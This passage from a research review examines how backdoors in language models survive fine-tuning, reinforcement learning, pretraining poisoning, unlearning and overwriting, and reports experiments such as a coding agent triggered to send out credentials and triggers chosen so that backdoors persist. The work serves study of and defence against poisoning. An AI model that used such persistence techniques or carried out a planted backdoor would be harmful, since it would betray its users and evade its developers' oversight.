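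The differences were larger in two bigger models. The table gives ASR in percent at release, after training on the film reviews, and after training on the mathematics and programming.

| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| Trigger chosen for high initial ASR | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| Weights edited directly | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
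| Trigger chosen for gradient agreement | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

These results support the idea that gradient agreement protects a backdoor, but they do not isolate its effect, because the models may also have learned some triggers more strongly than others. The similarity of 0.20 is also hard to reconcile with the simple theory. Because it is positive, a small clean step should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor, yet ASR fell by 30 points. This may be because the researchers computed gradients with respect to the activations of the model's last layer, not its weights, or because the gradients changed direction during training.

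The directly edited backdoors kept their initial attack success rate (ASR), although nobody had tuned their gradients. But if their target was one of the two sentiment labels, an ASR of about 50% might be no better than chance.

The paper also derives an upper limit on the backdoor loss that combines direction with distance. In slightly simplified form, it is

L_p(θ + Δ) ≤ L_p(θ) + ½ · β · ‖Δ‖² − c · ‖Δ‖ · cos

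Here Δ is the weight displacement, cos is the similarity of the two gradients, and β and c are positive constants. Gradient agreement lowers the limit, but the middle term grows with the square of the distance and eventually outweighs this effect. The limit stays at or below the starting loss only while the displacement is shorter than 2 · c · cos / β. Raising the similarity from 0.2 to 0.6 would triple that distance. The paper concludes that perfectly aligned gradients prevent fine-tuning from raising the backdoor loss, but its formula supports this only within that distance.

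### Methods that limit forgetting

Developers who want a model to keep its old skills can freeze some of the weights or mix examples of the old task into the new data, which is called replay. The researchers compared both methods with ordinary training on mathematics and programming, using the 1.5B Qwen model and the trigger chosen for gradient agreement. The figures are percentages.

| Second round of fine-tuning | ASR | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
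|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67 | 81 | 46 | 46 |
| All weights, with replay | 100 | 88 | 41 | 46 |
| Some weights frozen | 100 | 95 | 58 | 10 |

The methods that best preserved the model's skill with film reviews also preserved the backdoor attached to that skill, as the forgetting account predicts. The result for freezing also fits the distance explanation, since frozen weights cannot move. Replay is harder to interpret because it may have kept the weights closer to their starting point, or the replayed reviews may have produced updates that favoured the backdoor.

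Replay does not protect every backdoor. The second round of fine-tuning in the earlier comparison also included replay, yet the ASR of the Llama backdoor whose trigger was chosen for a high initial rate fell from 77% to 29%. Clean examples of the old task apparently preserve a backdoor only if the updates from training on them support it, or at least do not oppose it.

### Training a coding agent

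*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* follows a backdoor through the training of a coding agent, a language model that works on software by running commands and reading the results. When a certain comment appears in the code, the backdoored agent tries to send a file of credentials to the attacker. The researchers installed this backdoor in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, and its ASR was 100% in each. They then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on 5,000 successful work sessions without the trigger, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving software problems.

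They also modified a copy of each backdoored model to raise its strength, which measures how probable the attacker's output is, and its compatibility, which measures how far the clean gradient favours that output.

| Model | Backdoor | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Original | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| 3B | Modified | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% | 22% |
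| 7B | Original | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| 7B | Modified | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | Original | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |
| 30B | Modified | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% | 36% |

The 7B model's backdoor survived best of the original backdoors. It was also the strongest and had the least opposed gradients. In separate trials, the researchers varied either strength or gradient compatibility while keeping the other nearly constant. The attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning was 23% for the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for the strongest. ASR also generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

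A backdoor's strength, the negative logarithm of its loss, is closely related to the lead of the attacker's response over the alternatives. For a confident one-token response, the loss is about e^(−lead), so strength and lead are nearly equal. A stronger backdoor therefore has a larger lead for clean training to reduce.

However, neither measure predicts survival well across models. The modified 30B model scored highest on both, but its ASR after fine-tuning was half that of the modified 7B model. Positive compatibility also implies that clean training should strengthen a backdoor at first, yet fine-tuning still weakened the backdoors in the modified models. These measures describe the starting weights, and the models may have moved far from them over 3,000 steps.

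To test whether the original 7B backdoor would eventually disappear, the researchers trained the model for another 3,100 steps on the same sessions, but ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. They then trained a model with an ASR of 17% for 3,100 steps on 4,871 new sessions in which an agent had failed to solve the problem, and ASR fell to 2%. The larger drop on new sessions fits the forgetting account, since the model had already trained on the original ones. The new sessions also differed in quality, so the comparison does not show whether novelty or quality mattered.

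Reinforcement learning hardly changed ASR in the main tests, but it probably hardly moved the weights either. It used a hundredth of the fine-tuning learning rate and a twentieth as many steps. If step length was proportional to learning rate, the weights moved about one two-thousandth as far. The distance explanation would therefore predict that the backdoor survives this stage, and we can learn little from its survival about reinforcement learning itself.

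In an earlier version of the experiment, the original 7B backdoor's ASR unexpectedly rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning, on a test that placed the trigger near the start of a session. A very small displacement can apparently change ASR a lot, perhaps because the attacker's response and an ordinary one were almost equally probable on many prompts.

### Poison in the pretraining data

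In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 0.6 to 13 billion weights. They scattered poisoned documents randomly through the data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on about a billion tokens between poisoned documents, compared with about 48 million for the smallest.

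The largest model did not need more poisoned documents, as it should have if clean text quickly erased what a model learned from each one. It might have made up for the erasure by learning more from each document, but halving or doubling the amount of clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference. Clean pretraining therefore seems to erode this kind of backdoor slowly.

Souly and colleagues observed the erosion directly in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. After ASR reached about 100%, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and ASR slowly declined. The rate of decline depended on how they mixed the poisoned examples with clean ones. In one comparison, the backdoor that faded faster at first had the higher ASR after 3,000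 steps. Distance to the edge of a backdoor region cannot explain this reversal unless the two models also moved through weight space at different speeds or in different directions.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the stages that turn a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on example answers and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After both stages, a backdoor that made the model output gibberish still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. A backdoor that made the model repeat its prompt also survived, but one that made it comply with harmful requests did not.

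The chatbot training included safe answers to harmful requests, so it opposed the compliance backdoor more directly than the other backdoors. The compliance backdoor may also never have formed properly. A model that has not yet learned to refuse may comply with harmful requests anyway, in which case the trigger would have made little difference during pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues gave only example outputs for the models before chatbot training, so the two possibilities are hard to tell apart.

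The same difficulty arises in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models from random weights into agents that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens, then used clean data for fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. ASR was low after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format. The backdoor appeared once clean fine-tuning taught them that format. A low ASR can therefore mean that the backdoor association is already in a model's weights but the model cannot yet express it.

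Once the backdoor had appeared, later stages hardly affected it. In the 4B model, the attack success rate (ASR) for an ordinary-text trigger was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For a rare-string trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Smaller models had lower rates. With the ordinary-text trigger, final ASR was 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 13.1% for the 0.6B model. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the attacker's command.

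These percentages are not comparable with most others because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. An 8% chance of success on every attempt would give an ASR of 93%. The ASR also depended on how the poisoned documents presented the association. With the same amount of poison and the same ordinary trigger, a different presentation gave the 4B model a final ASR of only 3.2%.

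### Unlearning one backdoor and losing others

In these pipelines, the developer does not know about the backdoor. A defender who suspects one could plant another and then train the model to ignore its trigger, hoping to remove both. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests this idea on Llama and Qwen models, each given eight backdoors triggered by different sets of three unusual words. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or made it state one of two names.

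They then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. Each run lasted 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, and 1% of the examples contained the trigger followed by ordinary text. A control run used text without triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the control left all eight backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting did not explain any removal within 20 steps. Unlearning the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the case also removed the French one. Unlearning one of the fixed-name backdoors left the French backdoor almost intact.

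The effect also held across training stages. In Gaperon, a family of models whose French and German backdoors were introduced during pretraining, unlearning either one removed both and weakened the lower-case backdoor added later.

To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how different runs changed the model's internal activity. They took prompts containing the trigger of a backdoor b and measured how much each component's activity at the last token differed before and after training. The components were the attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) between training run i and the run that unlearned b directly is

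CASD(i, b) = Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|

where dᵢ(ℓ) and d_b(ℓ) are the average changes in component ℓ, and the sum covers all components. A low value means that the two runs changed each component by similar amounts.

Backdoors with lower CASD tended to have lower remaining ASR, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 for the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 for Gaperon. ASR typically stayed high until CASD fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply, as expected if training gradually reduced the attacker's response's lead over other responses. Measuring activity changes by straight-line distance instead of angle lowered the correlation for Qwen3-8B from 0.90 to 0.73.

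CASD may measure how much a run changes the components more than how closely its pattern of changes matches the direct run's. Suppose unlearning b directly changes two components by 0.4 and 0.2. A run that changes them by 0.1 and 0.1 has a CASD of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and so does a run with a different pattern, 0.2 and 0. Whenever every change is smaller than the corresponding change in the direct run, CASD equals the direct run's total change minus the other run's. CASD also doesn't account for direction, so two runs could push a component's activity in opposite directions and still have a CASD of zero.

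Part of the correlation is also unsurprising, because the measurements use triggered prompts, and a model that stops writing French in response to a trigger must process those prompts differently. CASD is therefore partly another way of observing the removal. Calculating it requires the trigger, so a defender could not use it to predict the removal of an unknown backdoor.

The triggers' shared format could explain some of the transfer more simply, since the model may have learned to ignore any group of three odd words. To test this, the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the emoji trigger still noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but unlearning the French trigger had little effect on the emoji backdoor. They tested only this pair, which had not shown especially strong transfer before.

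### Installing one backdoor over another

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an existing backdoor when a defender installs a second one. They ran 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B agents that handle files, email and bank accounts. Installing the second backdoor failed in 15 experiments. Among the other 100, the second backdoor erased the original in 56, while the original persisted in 15 and partly survived in 10. In the remaining 19, the model generally still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action. In eight of these, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time.

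When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original action never persisted. This suggests that the two backdoors shared some of the model's internal mechanisms, which the second backdoor took over.

The experiments do not show that the second backdoor itself caused the erasures. Installing it took two more epochs of training on data that was half ordinary examples, and Huang and colleagues did not do a matching run on ordinary examples alone. The control in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* cannot substitute for that run because it used different models, data and amounts of training.

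Training the agent to ignore the second trigger removed most of what was left, and the original trigger's attack success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. However, the model's intermediate layers could still show traces of the original trigger, so some of these backdoors may only have been suppressed. Backdoors installed together were harder to displace. Installing a later backdoor erased only 28 of 78, although unlearning one known backdoor in a group removed 52 of the 60 others.

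Huang and colleagues also reinstalled five backdoors that had survived, using training examples written by a different model. ASR at installation was 100% with either set of examples, but the second backdoor now erased four of the five. As in the pretraining experiments, how a model learned a backdoor affected how long it lasted.

### Activation change and weight distance

No study appears to have compared how well similarity of activation change and weight distance predict backdoor removal. Huang and colleagues come closest, in a preliminary analysis of eight experiments. They measured the overlap between the 50,000 weights that changed most when they installed the original backdoor and the 50,000 that changed most when they installed the second. They did the same for the most-changed neurons.

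| Fate of the original backdoor | Overlap in weights | Overlap in neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Erased (three cases) | 0.5%, 1.7%, 6.1% | 66%, 71%, 78% |
| Persisted (two cases) | 0.6%, 3.1% | 71%, 78% |

Neither kind of overlap separates the erased backdoors from the persistent ones. The weight overlaps are small but far above the overlap expected by chance, which would be less than 0.001% in a model with 8 billion weights. Overlap also differs from distance, since two updates can change the same weights by very different amounts or in opposite directions.

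*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* provides indirect evidence that how far the weights move does not by itself determine whether a backdoor is removed. Its unlearning runs for a given model started from the same weights, used the same learning rate, number of steps and type of text, and differed mainly in 1% of the examples. They probably moved the weights about equally far, yet some removed the French backdoor and others left it working. Raising the learning rate increased the average effect on other backdoors, so distance may still matter when the weights move in the right direction.

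Researchers could use these runs to compare the explanations directly by recording, for each run, the length of the weight displacement, its angle to the displacement from unlearning the backdoor directly, the total change in activity, and CASD. If CASD predicted ASR no better than the total change in activity, similarity would not be the explanation. If the angle predicted ASR better than the length did, direction would be the factor missing from the distance explanation.
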